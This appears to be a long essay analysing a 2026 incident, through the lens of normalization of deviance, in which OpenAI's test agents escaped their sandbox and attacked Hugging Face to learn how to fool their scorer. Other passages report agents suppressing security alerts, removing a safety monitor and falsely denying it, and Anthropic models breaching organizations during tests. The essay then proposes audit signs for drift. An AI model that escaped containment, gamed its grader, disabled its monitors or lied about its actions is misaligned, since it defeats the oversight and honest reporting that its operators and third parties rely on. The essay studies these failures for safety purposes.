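Wijk and colleagues think the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents expected it to check whether they had solved each task by the intended method. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already obtained by cheating.

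Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. On 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the same internal server. Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs and by the next day had linked the agents to the attack.

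Security monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 19 July, and both led responders to ExploitGym. The first came two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems, when stopping the test could still have prevented the attack. The second came six days after the attack ended, by which time the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computer clusters.

### How the four conditions apply

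The events before the attack match different parts of Vaughan's account, and none clearly meets all four conditions.

| Event | A standard existed | Staff noticed a departure | They judged it acceptable | That judgement became the next baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-May sighting | Yes | Yes | No decision recorded | No evidence |
| Alert of 27 June | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least for that test | No evidence |
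| Outage of 4 July | Yes | Yes | No, they made repairs first | No evidence |
| Internal tests without production safeguards | Not for these tests | The omission was deliberate | Yes | Possible, but undocumented |

The June alert is the closest match to normalization of deviance. OpenAI had meant the agents to stay isolated, responders saw that they were not, and the on-call staff let the test continue. That decision could have become a baseline only if somebody had relied on it later, but the leaders handling the outage apparently didn't know what the June responders had found. The attack also came less than seven weeks after the May sighting, which leaves little time for a belief that the risk was acceptable to spread through an organization.

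The May sighting looks more like structural secrecy. OpenAI says that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident, and that responding to it can take several specialist teams. A security engineer would want to know how an intruder got into a server, while a researcher in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, would ask why the agents were trying to get in and whether they would try again. The July responders answered the security question well enough to restart the tests, but they needed answers to the alignment questions to judge whether restarting was safe.

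NASA's managers received weakened versions of the foam warnings, but OpenAI's May warning may never have reached the people who needed it. Both are failures of communication. Better summaries would have helped NASA's managers, but OpenAI needed a rule about whom to tell.

The missing safeguards look more like an accepted exception. The models OpenAI sells run with filters that block dangerous hacking requests, instructions to stay within bounds and, in some products, a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI left these off for ExploitGym to measure what the models could do without them, which is a sensible reason to switch off a filter that would refuse the task.

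Avoiding lower test scores is a poor reason for leaving out monitoring, because a monitor that only raises alerts would not have lowered the scores. OpenAI has AI monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and raise an alert if the agent seems to be misbehaving. Before the attack, OpenAI ran these monitors on many of its main training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests.

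An exception like this can become more dangerous even if nobody changes it. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but its models later proved able to escape by combining previously unknown flaws. The documented operating envelope had stayed the same while the agents became more capable. Revalidation would have meant checking that the sandbox could still contain each stronger model before running the model in it.

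That is drift, but it becomes normalization of deviance only if staff saw earlier escapes from tests and decided they were acceptable. The June decision is one such case. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. If the researchers knew this at the time, more people had grown used to the behaviour than OpenAI's account suggests. But they may just as well have learned it from the investigation in July and August.

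### What OpenAI thinks its safeguards would have changed

OpenAI has estimated what would have happened with its other safeguards in place. All the estimates are its own:

- With the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall to less than a hundredth of its original level. Preliminary tests with the settings for Codex, its coding agent, gave a similar result.
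- The model that reviews risky actions in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.
- The monitoring system in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI doesn't name the model it used for the first estimate, and by 25 July it had stopped running the one that led the attack. A hundredfold reduction would also leave some attempts. If the reduction had applied equally to every agent, seven would have joined the attack instead of 700. Seven agents might have achieved very little without discoveries shared by hundreds of others, but in a test with many more agents, hundreds could still join an attack.

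The third estimate benefits from hindsight. When OpenAI reviewed its old training and test runs, it improved its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack. If the deployed system includes those improvements, the estimate shows how well OpenAI could catch the same attack again. It is weaker evidence of what the early-July monitors would have caught, or of how well the monitors would detect a different kind of attack.

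Outsiders have not confirmed these figures. Wijk and colleagues had agreed on a scope that did not include assessing the safeguards, but they thought the filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

Nobody stopped the test after the alert of 27 June. Even if the estimates are accurate, earlier warnings would have changed the outcome only if the responders had also made a different decision.

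### Whether the response improved

OpenAI's new rules address that decision. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Under the new 30-minute rule, a test with an unexplained severe alert stops unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong. In June the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Thiokol's engineers had faced the opposite burden of proof, since they were expected to show that launching was unsafe.

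The rule covers only the most severe alerts, so it still depends on how OpenAI classifies them. A company under pressure to finish a training run could choose a milder label, as NASA did for the foam loss of October 2002, without breaking the rule.

OpenAI also paused some training in August so that staff could work on security. It now requires its monitors to read agents' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes weaken the claim that OpenAI simply got used to the risk, because the company tightened its standard even though this hindered its own research.

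The new arrangements were tested on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). An alert flagged the run within minutes, but OpenAI did not stop it until hours later.

Detection was much faster than in July, when eight days passed between the first breach of Hugging Face and the alert that exposed it, but the decision to stop was still slow. Either the staff missed the 30-minute limit for severe alerts in September, or OpenAI treated an agent's escape from its internet restrictions as less than severe, ten weeks after agents had done the same thing before attacking another company. Delays of hours matter because in July, agents took less than 13 hours to get from running commands on a single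 Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

By 25 September OpenAI had announced a much wider pause, covering other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, and the Press Trust of India linked it to the run of 20 September. Either way, OpenAI did more than it had in July, when it resumed testing within two days of repairing a server. It said it would restart training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

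Two incidents in October exposed a weakness in the monitoring itself. On 3 October, an agent working on an internal testing system had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat service Slack. It applied the instruction to safety notifications too and suppressed automatic security alerts, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports. Three days later, another agent removed a safety monitor while copying code, then wrongly denied doing so. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

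Nobody at OpenAI had approved these changes, so they are not examples of people accepting a departure from a standard. But they do undermine the main remedy the company adopted after July, because an alert suppressed by an agent cannot start a 30-minute clock. OpenAI also said that the two incidents were not among its most severe. If it ranks alerts the same way, the rule might not have applied even if alerts had arrived.

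OpenAI disclosed both cases on 20 October and said it was making monitoring harder for agents to disable. It had no satisfying explanation and was testing whether its models tend to avoid being watched. Clearer instructions may be enough if an agent has merely read an instruction too broadly, but if it tends to look for excuses to escape monitoring, treating each case as a misunderstanding would normalize a dangerous fault.

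In the same period, three of Anthropic's models breached three real organizations during evaluations that dated back to April, and a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had configured the tests wrongly. If its staff didn't know this while the tests were running, the second condition isn't met, because nobody noticed a departure and accepted it. OpenAI's case is better evidence for normalization because some of its staff saw what was happening. Anthropic later halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

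### Robinson's criticism and the replies

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned after the attack and criticized the company in an essay for The Atlantic. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its framework for assessing dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

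Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that this approach begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one mistake doesn't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues had worked on keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

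Robinson's description fits the restart of 7 July, when OpenAI repaired the faults it had found and carried on. But criticism of a company's culture can't explain why specific people let a test continue, and his job was to write reports on models before launch. His evidence is strongest on the pressure of the release schedule, because he worked under it. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. OpenAI's published account of May to July doesn't show whether that pressure influenced the on-call advice or the decision to restart.

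OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The pauses in August and September support its claim that it slows down when needed. But in July its own agents took control of parts of its research systems, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it keeps its models within what it can safely manage.

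Joshua Achiam, a current OpenAI employee, called Robinson's main point "substantial and correct", according to extracts in the newsletter thezvi. He agreed that the AI field had not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields.

Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as a "massive success" in a reply to Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who regretted helping to spread the idea. Roon argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale up much further, companies will have learned this by deploying it in stages. Brundage accepts that some lessons come only from experience, but he objects to companies releasing products with flaws they already know about when this speeds up the release without speeding up the learning.

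Brundage's distinction is also useful for internal tests. Running ExploitGym could teach OpenAI something it didn't know about its models. But after 27 June, some of its staff already knew that the agents were attacking systems outside their assigned tasks, and they could have investigated that without continuing the test.

Achiam also said that practices that worked for the models of 2025 were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents a year later. If he is right, OpenAI could have kept the same standard all year and still taken on much more risk, without anyone excusing any anomalies.

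## Other explanations that fit the same events

An organization whose system fails may not have normalized deviance. Its managers may have understood the risk and taken it, or neglected precautions that any competent firm would take. The system may have been so complicated that it failed even though nobody had relaxed a standard. Or the organization may have loosened a rule for good reasons and then been unlucky. These explanations can overlap, but they predict different evidence in the organization's records and call for different remedies.

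| Explanation | What records from the time should show | What should reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | Staff discuss each departure and compare it with the last one they accepted | Judging every departure against the original standard |
| Knowing trade-off | Managers understand the danger and weigh it against cost or delay | Penalties, or giving someone else the power to stop work |
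| Negligence | A well-known precaution is missing and nobody has examined why | Taking precautions that already exist |
| Normal accident | Parts that met their standards interact in a way nobody foresaw | Simpler systems that leave more time to react |
| Justified learning | Relevant safety evidence comes before the looser standard | Nothing, unless new evidence contradicts the old |

### Managers who knew the risk

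Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied industrial accidents, objected that Vaughan's explanation replaces power with culture. His objection implies that beliefs about O-rings mattered less on the night before Challenger's launch than who could overrule whom. Four managers at Thiokol could overrule their engineers, and NASA was a major customer of the company.

In *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, Dekker and Nyce (2013) make a similar complaint about safety research in general. They think safety researchers picture organizations as more harmonious than they are, and often ask junior staff to speak up without proposing to change who has power over them. A hospital may train surgical residents to question senior surgeons, for example, but the residents still need letters of recommendation from those surgeons.

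In *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey (2009) argues that explaining disasters by "safety culture" hides conflicts of interest and often shifts responsibility onto the workers with the least authority. She lists Vaughan among the sociologists who are more sceptical of such explanations. Vaughan also names production pressure and reporting lines as causes, so her account allows power some role. But a theory about shared belief explains less when somebody still sees the danger and loses the argument.

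We would expect objections to fade if people have normalized a fault and stopped seeing the danger, but to continue and be overruled if managers are relying on their power. Thiokol's calculations helped set the limit on acceptable erosion in 1984, which fits normalization. But some of its engineers had lost confidence in the seals by the summer of 1985 and argued against the final launch, which fits Perrow's objection better. Their opposition is also compatible with Vaughan's finding that the managers followed the rules, because the rules gave managers the final decision.

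Cost alone doesn't explain why NASA tolerated foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank. If managers were trading safety for money, they should have been least careful when caution was most expensive. But in 2002, despite a tight schedule, NASA grounded every orbiter over a fault it recognized as dangerous.

A decision can also involve both calculation and normalization. A manager who weighs a costly delay against a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster may reasonably decide to launch. If that figure is too low because the organization has spent years accepting damage, the manager is calculating honestly, but from an estimate that normalization has distorted. Vaughan wants researchers to study decisions to break rules in the settings where people make them, to find out how those settings shape what people want.

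### Missing precautions

Cybersecurity practitioners have mostly blamed the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic on companies that failed to take basic precautions, according to an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. The essay partly agrees, arguing that OpenAI did too little to control its agents and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But it doesn't consider the problem solved, because controls that can contain today's agents may not contain more capable ones.

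If negligence is the explanation, the precaution should have been missing all along, and nobody should have thought much about its absence. Normalization of deviance requires people to notice a departure from a standard and judge it acceptable. Uber fits negligence better because its self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan to depart from.

The evidence about OpenAI is mixed. The company did not run its AI monitors on the tests that led to the attack, which looks like neglect. But the staff who answered the alert of 27 June advised letting the test continue, so somebody had considered the problem and accepted it.

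Calling a company negligent means judging its conduct against what others could reasonably expect, but doesn't explain that conduct. The company may have skipped a precaution to save money, or because its staff had stopped seeing the need for it. The newsletter calls for companies to be liable for what their agents do. Liability should work well against a firm that skips precautions to save money. It may do less to persuade staff who believe they have done enough, although insurers and lawyers could make them reconsider.

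The claim that known methods would have prevented the attack also benefits from hindsight about how the agents got out. But the newsletter admits having been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, which suggests that the lapses at OpenAI surprised even observers who were fairly optimistic about AI safety.

### Failures without drift

According to Perrow's theory of normal accidents, some systems will eventually fail however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and are so tightly coupled that a failure in one spreads before anyone can stop it.

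The usual example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and operators made important decisions while misunderstanding the reactor's condition. Barkett and colleagues think normalization also played a part, because staff had handled small anomalies with informal workarounds for years. They call the two explanations complementary, but the explanations have different implications for what would have helped. If Perrow is right, some other combination of faults would probably have caused an accident eventually, whereas if workarounds were the main cause, the plant could have prevented the accident by reporting and analysing each anomaly.

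A normal accident can happen without similar but milder events before it. The sociologist Barry Turner thought that warning signs nearly always come before an accident, as Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) note in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. Challenger had many warning signs, because the joint that failed was known to have been returning with damage for years. Perrow himself did not regard Challenger as a normal accident.

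Cruise's dragging accident fits Perrow's theory better than it fits normalization of deviance. An unusual collision, a mistaken classification and a manoeuvre meant to improve safety combined to injure someone, and there is no known series of milder cases. The attack on Hugging Face partly fits both. Hundreds of agents shared discoveries and combined flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about, but staff had seen agents evade the same restrictions three times before.

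Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize Perrow's theory and a more optimistic rival for narrow definitions, ambiguous concepts and confusing reliability with safety. The ambiguity is a serious problem because, without an agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, people can call almost any accident normal once it has happened. A system can also be reliable but unsafe. The Cruise car did what its programmers intended it to do after a side impact, and that hurt the woman underneath it.

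### Standards that were too strict

Some rules should be dropped, and a departure from a rule may mean that it is badly designed. Sedlar and colleagues describe hospital staff who skip a scanning step because the barcode scanner keeps failing, and clinicians who leave out procedures to spare patients discomfort. One of the papers they reviewed reports that shortcuts in the oil and gas industry rarely lead to serious safety problems and often help a company meet its targets.

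Another paper in the review, by Larry Heimann, describes a "cycle of failure" much like the fine-tuning that Starbuck and Milliken described. Managers of a new organization worry mostly about causing an accident, but after a run of successes they worry more about wasting time and money on unnecessary precautions. A sensible organization would also look for precautions it doesn't need, but before dropping one it would have evidence about that particular precaution, rather than just a long period without accidents.

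Learning should also tighten standards sometimes, whereas normalization only loosens them. Shuttle anomaly reports show how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Dillon and several colleagues found that reports became less frequent over successive missions before each of the two disasters. They thought NASA was more likely to have stopped treating the problems as anomalies than to have been solving them. The physical evidence supports this for foam at least, because tanks kept shedding roughly as much of it as before.

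AI companies' version of the learning argument is iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems gradually, which Robinson criticized at OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who regrets promoting the idea, thinks it may have made sense briefly in the era of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In an exchange reproduced by thezvi, the OpenAI employee roon argued that even discovering AI's dangers through iterative deployment would count in its favour. Brundage replied that people use the term to mean very different things. He has no regrets if it only means getting some real-world experience instead of holding systems back forever, but he wrote that he should have foreseen it would end up "giving license to sloppiness".

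Roon's defence is hard to test because a safe release counts as a success and a dangerous one as a lesson. A better test is Brundage's question of whether the company already knew about the flaw. If it knew, tolerating the flaw again in the next release would look like normalization. If it did not know, the release may have been the only way to find out, but the company still has to show that what it learned was worth the harm.

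Robinson objects even to releasing systems whose flaws nobody has found yet. He argues that iterative deployment makes periodic failures inevitable and that these will become more serious as models become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. A method that was reasonable when failures did little harm can therefore become unreasonable even if nobody changes it.

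### What 33 studies found

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed how researchers had applied normalization of deviance outside the space programme. In February 2021 they searched four academic databases for that phrase and for "risk normalization", and found 147 papers. They kept 33 about safety in high-risk industries, leaving out papers that dealt only with the shuttle disasters and 20 whose full text they could not get.

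The first author then extracted and coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped the codes into seven themes:

- people becoming used to risk
- production pressure
- the design of procedures and workplaces
- leadership
- culture
- a lack of negative consequences
- the organization's response to early warnings

The team combined these into a model of a loop in which pressure and poorly designed procedures encourage people to depart from the rules, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes normal. The loop continues until the organization responds to a warning or suffers a loss.

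The themes appeared across the main industries, though not equally often. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Only three of those papers discussed people becoming used to risk, compared with eight of the nine on energy and process industries. The team suggests that healthcare workers may be less open about growing used to risk because medicine so heavily emphasizes individual blame.

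Barkett and colleagues cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues as "consistent evidence" of the same dynamics in every industry it examined. But Sedlar and colleagues call their model preliminary and say it needs testing before any serious use. Of the 33 papers they reviewed, 21 relied on secondary data rather than new data, and seven of the others were case studies. Only one person coded the papers, and the team did not grade them for quality. The review includes only two papers on aviation and one on nuclear power.

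The review's search method is a bigger problem for anyone comparing explanations. The review included only papers that discussed normalization, so it would have missed a study that blamed the same sort of accident on negligence or complexity, unless that study also used one of the search terms. The review is good evidence of what researchers mean by the concept, but it can't show how often the concept is the right explanation.

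### Cases that ended in disaster

Studying only disasters can make a harmless habit look like a cause. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies have come to accept some departure from their own standards, and 1% of companies have a disaster whether or not they have done this. Investigators who study the ten disasters will find normalization of deviance in about nine of them. They could easily conclude that it is dangerous, although it makes no difference here. To test that conclusion, they would have to compare the disaster rates of the 900 and the other 100.

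Such comparisons are rare because companies that avoid disaster have little reason to open their files, and no commission investigates an organization that loosened a rule, saved some money and hurt nobody. Barkett and colleagues say they picked their three historical cases for the quality of the records, and that the cases show how normalization works but not how often it ends in failure.

Even a large failure can attract little attention if it does no visible harm. Dekker and Nyce give the example of the *Stuyvesant*, an oil tanker that leaked about a million gallons into the Gulf of Alaska two years before the Exxon Valdez disaster. The oil never reached the shore, and hardly anyone noticed.

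Hindsight is another source of distortion. Once investigators know that an O-ring failed, they can pick out every earlier document about O-rings, but the engineers received those documents among reports on many other faults. Researchers could reduce this bias by giving reviewers records from both safe and unsafe organizations, with the outcomes removed, and asking them to identify the unsafe ones. If the reviewers do no better than chance, the warning signs are clear only afterwards.

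These problems don't always favour normalization. Perrow observed that accident investigators usually start by assuming the operator made a mistake, and stop if they can show it. Blaming the design would be expensive, and blaming management would threaten the people in charge. Dekker and Nyce write that after two Boeing 737 crashes, Boeing's representatives insisted the pilots had pressed the wrong rudder pedal, but the cause turned out to be a part of the rudder system that needed a costly repair. Investigators who stop at the operator will miss both a history of accepted faults and a manager's knowing choice.

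### Learning or normalization at AI companies

In their September 2026 paper, Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms make the laboratories building the most advanced AI prone to drift. Three are known from the NASA case: production pressure, structural secrecy and false assurance from prior success. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight, as regulators become less able or willing to challenge the companies they regulate.

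Barkett and colleagues use Boeing's 737 MAX as their example of eroded oversight. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had gradually given the software more authority, judging each change acceptable, and left it dependent on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Barkett and colleagues see a parallel in AI companies, which write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

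Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their argument. The full evidence for normalization exists only after a failure, so they can't prove that it is happening now. Engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but they often can't tell whether a model's odd behaviour is an anomaly. AI companies are also much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were, and the paper sometimes treats companies and governments as if they worked alike. The main signs it cites, such as resignations by safety researchers and repeated changes to safety policies, would also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions.

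One proposed way to tell learning from normalization of deviance is to look at what happened before each policy revision and how the policy changed. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and thresholds for dangerous capabilities should become more precise or stricter. If companies are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, the wording should become more permissive, and provisions for adjusting to competitors should become more firmly established.

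OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, is one candidate for the test. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI presented the April 2025 revision as a way to focus on the most serious risks and make its rules clearer.

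In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on. The new policy also added regular risk reports and published safety plans.

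Both revisions allow for competition, as Barkett and colleagues would expect under normalization. But both companies said so openly. NASA's managers thought the shuttle was safe to fly, whereas these companies acknowledge a danger and argue that restraint by one company alone would not reduce it. That is closer to a knowing trade-off, which the test cannot distinguish from normalization. The next revision might show the difference. If Anthropic's staff compare the new wording only with the February version and no longer mention the original pledge, the baseline will have moved.

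Timing is weak evidence too, because rivals release models so often. If important releases come at random about once a month, 63 per cent of dates fall within a month after one, so a revision will often come soon after a rival's release just by chance.

Two revisions are also too few to show a pattern. If each were equally likely to look like learning or normalization, both would look like normalization a quarter of the time. It would take five in a row to bring that chance down to about 3 per cent, and someone would still have to judge each revision without knowing which theory it was supposed to support. The result also depends on which revisions are chosen. OpenAI adopted stricter rules on monitoring and pausing after the attack on Hugging Face, and these count as learning by the same test because they followed new safety information.

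## Signs of drift that can be checked before an incident

Normalization of deviance leaves traces in records that most companies already keep, so an employee or auditor with access to those records can look for it more directly than outsiders, who have to rely on published policies and recall filings. Nine of these traces are worth checking before a system has had a serious accident.

| Sign | Record to read | What to count |
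|---|---|---|
| Staff judge an anomaly against the last level they accepted | Slides and minutes of safety reviews | Reviews that leave out the original limit; total rise since the first approval |
| Managers renew a waiver without new evidence | Waivers and the test results attached to them | Renewals with no test result newer than the previous approval |
| A fault returns after a declared fix | Incident log and the notes that closed each case | Repeats of the same behaviour, per thousand chances for it to occur |
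| A temporary restriction ends without a new test | The order that imposed it, and later test reports | Restrictions lifted with no passed test in between |
| A safeguard goes before anyone has measured its replacement | Change log and settings | Removed safeguards whose replacement has no known failure rate |
| Permissions grow without a recorded decision | Live settings and logins, and the approved list | Live permissions missing from the approved list |
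| An alert takes a long time to stop the system | Time stamps on alerts and shutdowns | Alerts over the time limit; the longest delay |
| Objections go unanswered | Emails, tickets and minutes | Objections with no written answer; the age of the oldest |
| Critics have to prove danger | Minutes of reviews where the evidence was inconclusive | How many of these reviews ended in approval |

Chemical companies already count some of these signs. A survey by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers lists near misses, changes to plant and procedures, corrective actions after unplanned events, and the number of times a safety system activated. It also found that companies still needed help agreeing on what some of the measures mean.

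### A limit that moves with every review

A company can review a system regularly and still miss a moving baseline. In an invented example, a company approves an AI agent that takes 2 out-of-scope actions per 1,000 runs, such as opening a file unrelated to its task. At later reviews, staff may accept any rate up to 30 per cent above the last one they accepted.

| Review | Out-of-scope actions per 1,000 runs | Rise since last accepted level | Rise since approval |
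|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 2.0 | – | – |
| First | 2.5 | 25% | 25% |
| Second | 3.1 | 24% | 55% |
| Third | 3.9 | 26% | 95% |
| Fourth | 4.8 | 23% | 140% |

The agent passes all four reviews, although its rate has more than doubled. If the rule had allowed 30 per cent above the original level, the limit would have stayed at 2.6 per 1,000 and the agent would have failed the second review. The company's rule has no upper limit, so if the rate rose by the full 30 per cent at each of ten reviews, it would reach almost 28 per 1,000.

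A fixed limit works only if each review covers enough runs. Suppose the true rate is still 2 per 1,000 and out-of-scope actions occur independently. In 10,000 runs, the expected count is 20, and the count would exceed the limit of 26 by chance about 8 per cent of the time. It would reach 31 or more, as it did at the second review, only about 1 per cent of the time. But if each review covered only 1,000 runs, an unchanged agent would exceed the equivalent limit about a third of the time.

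The rate can also rise because the company has installed a better monitor. Staff can check this by running the new monitor on saved logs from the approval period. If it also detects 3.1 out-of-scope actions per 1,000 runs in those logs, the agent hasn't become worse, but the company approved it based on an undercount.

If the rise is real, the company should go back to the last version or set of permissions that met the original limit. If it decides instead that the limit was too strict, it needs to test what the extra actions could damage, and its minutes should give the full rise of 140 per cent as well as the latest rise of 23 per cent. In 1985, NASA's reviewers instead judged O-ring damage by whether it was within their experience.

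Renewing a waiver can be reasonable, for example when a replacement part takes a year to build and a temporary safeguard is in place until then. But a year without incidents is evidence that the waiver is safe only if the fault could have caused harm during that year. If the waiver is for braking in the rain, a year without rain provides no such evidence.

A company should renew a waiver only if the system passes a test that it could have failed. An expiry date alone isn't enough, because NASA renewed its O-ring waiver separately for each of six flights. If nobody has run the test by the expiry date, the company should stop the activity that the waiver covers.

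### Repairs that don't last

A fault may reappear because it has a new cause, because the fleet has grown, or because staff have become better at spotting it. Dividing the number of repeats by the number of chances for the fault to occur adjusts for fleet growth.

Pointing to a new cause is a weaker excuse when the same behaviour returns after a fix, as Waymo's repeated school-bus violations showed. When this happens, the company should reopen the old case, restore any restriction that applied before the fix, and then test the system in conditions like those of both the original failure and the latest one.

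Some restrictions can end without a test because the hazard has gone. A company that takes its cars off the road for a storm can send them out again when the streets are dry. But if the cars drove into flood water during the storm, the company should keep them off the road in heavy rain until they have passed a test.

When managers impose a restriction, it helps if they write down what result would end it. If they choose the test later, they may choose one they know the system will pass. The auditor should also check how closely the test resembled the original problem. Waymo had new software before its cars returned to freeways in the summer of 2026, but they drove into closed lanes again in October.

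### Safeguards, permissions and alerts

A company may remove a safeguard because it duplicates another or creates a danger of its own, as sudden braking can. An auditor can ask whether anyone has measured how well the replacement works. Ideally, the company runs the old and new safeguards together for a while. If the old one catches 40 hazards and the new one catches only 30 of those, the replacement misses a quarter of them, and the company can keep the old safeguard until the new one improves. Uber relied on the operator as its replacement and could have used videos it already had to measure how well that worked.

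Permissions can grow for harmless reasons too. An engineer may give an agent a login during an emergency and do the paperwork the next morning. An auditor can find such cases by comparing a list of everything the agent can now reach with what somebody approved. For a robotaxi, the auditor compares the streets, speeds and weather that the live software allows with those in the approved operating envelope. The company should withdraw any permission that isn't on the approved list, then test the agent with the ones people turn out to need before restoring them.

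Checking settings won't catch all drift, because people can also change how they work without changing a file. Scott Snook, who studied the 1994 friendly-fire shootdown of two American helicopters over Iraq, called this "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure", as *Rasmussen and practical drift* recounts. *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* (Acord, 2025) quotes a warning to US military leaders that newcomers who learn on the job may mistake a routine violation for the rule. An auditor could therefore ask the newest employees how they approve an agent's request or restart a stopped car, and compare their answers with the written procedure.

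The average delay between an alert and a stop can hide a very long one. Suppose staff stop 19 runs within five minutes of an alert and let one continue for six hours. The average delay is about 23 minutes, which would satisfy a 30-minute limit like the one OpenAI adopted after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The auditor should count the delays that exceeded the limit and read the file on the longest.

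A long delay may be harmless if staff quickly established that the alert was false and recorded why. If they didn't, the company can make the system pause automatically unless somebody clears the alert in time. The company should also send test alerts occasionally, because an alert that an agent has suppressed, as happened at OpenAI, won't appear in a list of slow responses.

### Objections and the burden of proof

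If an objection has no written answer, someone may have answered it well in conversation, or it may repeat an objection that someone had already answered. The auditor can ask the person who raised it. If that person never got a reply, the company should answer the objection before it expands the system further.

Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies formally record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to release. The last step is needed because a written answer alone may change nothing. In the three disasters they studied, both the concerns people raised and the decisions to overrule them had gone through proper procedures.

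An empty list of objections doesn't necessarily mean that nobody has concerns. Rodney Rocha never sent his strongest email about Columbia, so it would not have appeared on such a list. An anonymous survey that asks whether people have kept a safety concern to themselves could reveal some unreported concerns.

An auditor should look at decisions where the evidence was inconclusive and see whether the default was to approve the change. If such reviews nearly always end in approval, critics have to prove danger, as Thiokol's engineers had to before Challenger's launch. When a change is small, easy to reverse and already tested, it is fair to ask critics what the tests missed rather than stop the project until others prove it harmless.

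Gradual release doesn't solve this by itself because, as Barkett and colleagues point out, a company can release a system in stages and still treat moving to the next stage as normal unless somebody proves that something is wrong. They want each stage to require positive evidence of safety, and the people who can halt a release to be independent of those who want to ship it. When an auditor finds that objectors were expected to prove a system unsafe, the company should send the decision back with a list of the evidence it needs to proceed.

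Barkett and colleagues also recommend a "pre-mortem", in which staff work out, before a release, what plausible chain of decisions could make it fail. This lets critics describe a danger without proving it first.

### Why one sign proves little

Companies with no drift will also show some of these signs. If each of the nine signs has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in such a company, and the signs are independent, the company has a 61 per cent chance of showing at least one. Sidney Dekker has observed that people may depart from procedures as often before safe outcomes as before accidents, which is a reason to expect many such false alarms.

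Even a sign that is much more common in drifting teams can mislead if few teams are drifting. Suppose one team in ten is drifting, and a sign appears in 60 per cent of those teams and 20 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 teams, 240 would show the sign, but only 60 of those would be drifting. The other three-quarters would be sound, so it would make sense for an auditor to run a test or look more closely at the records before punishing anyone.

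Those percentages are invented. Whether real signs work this well is a question for studies that record a sign first and count accidents afterwards.

### What leading indicators have predicted

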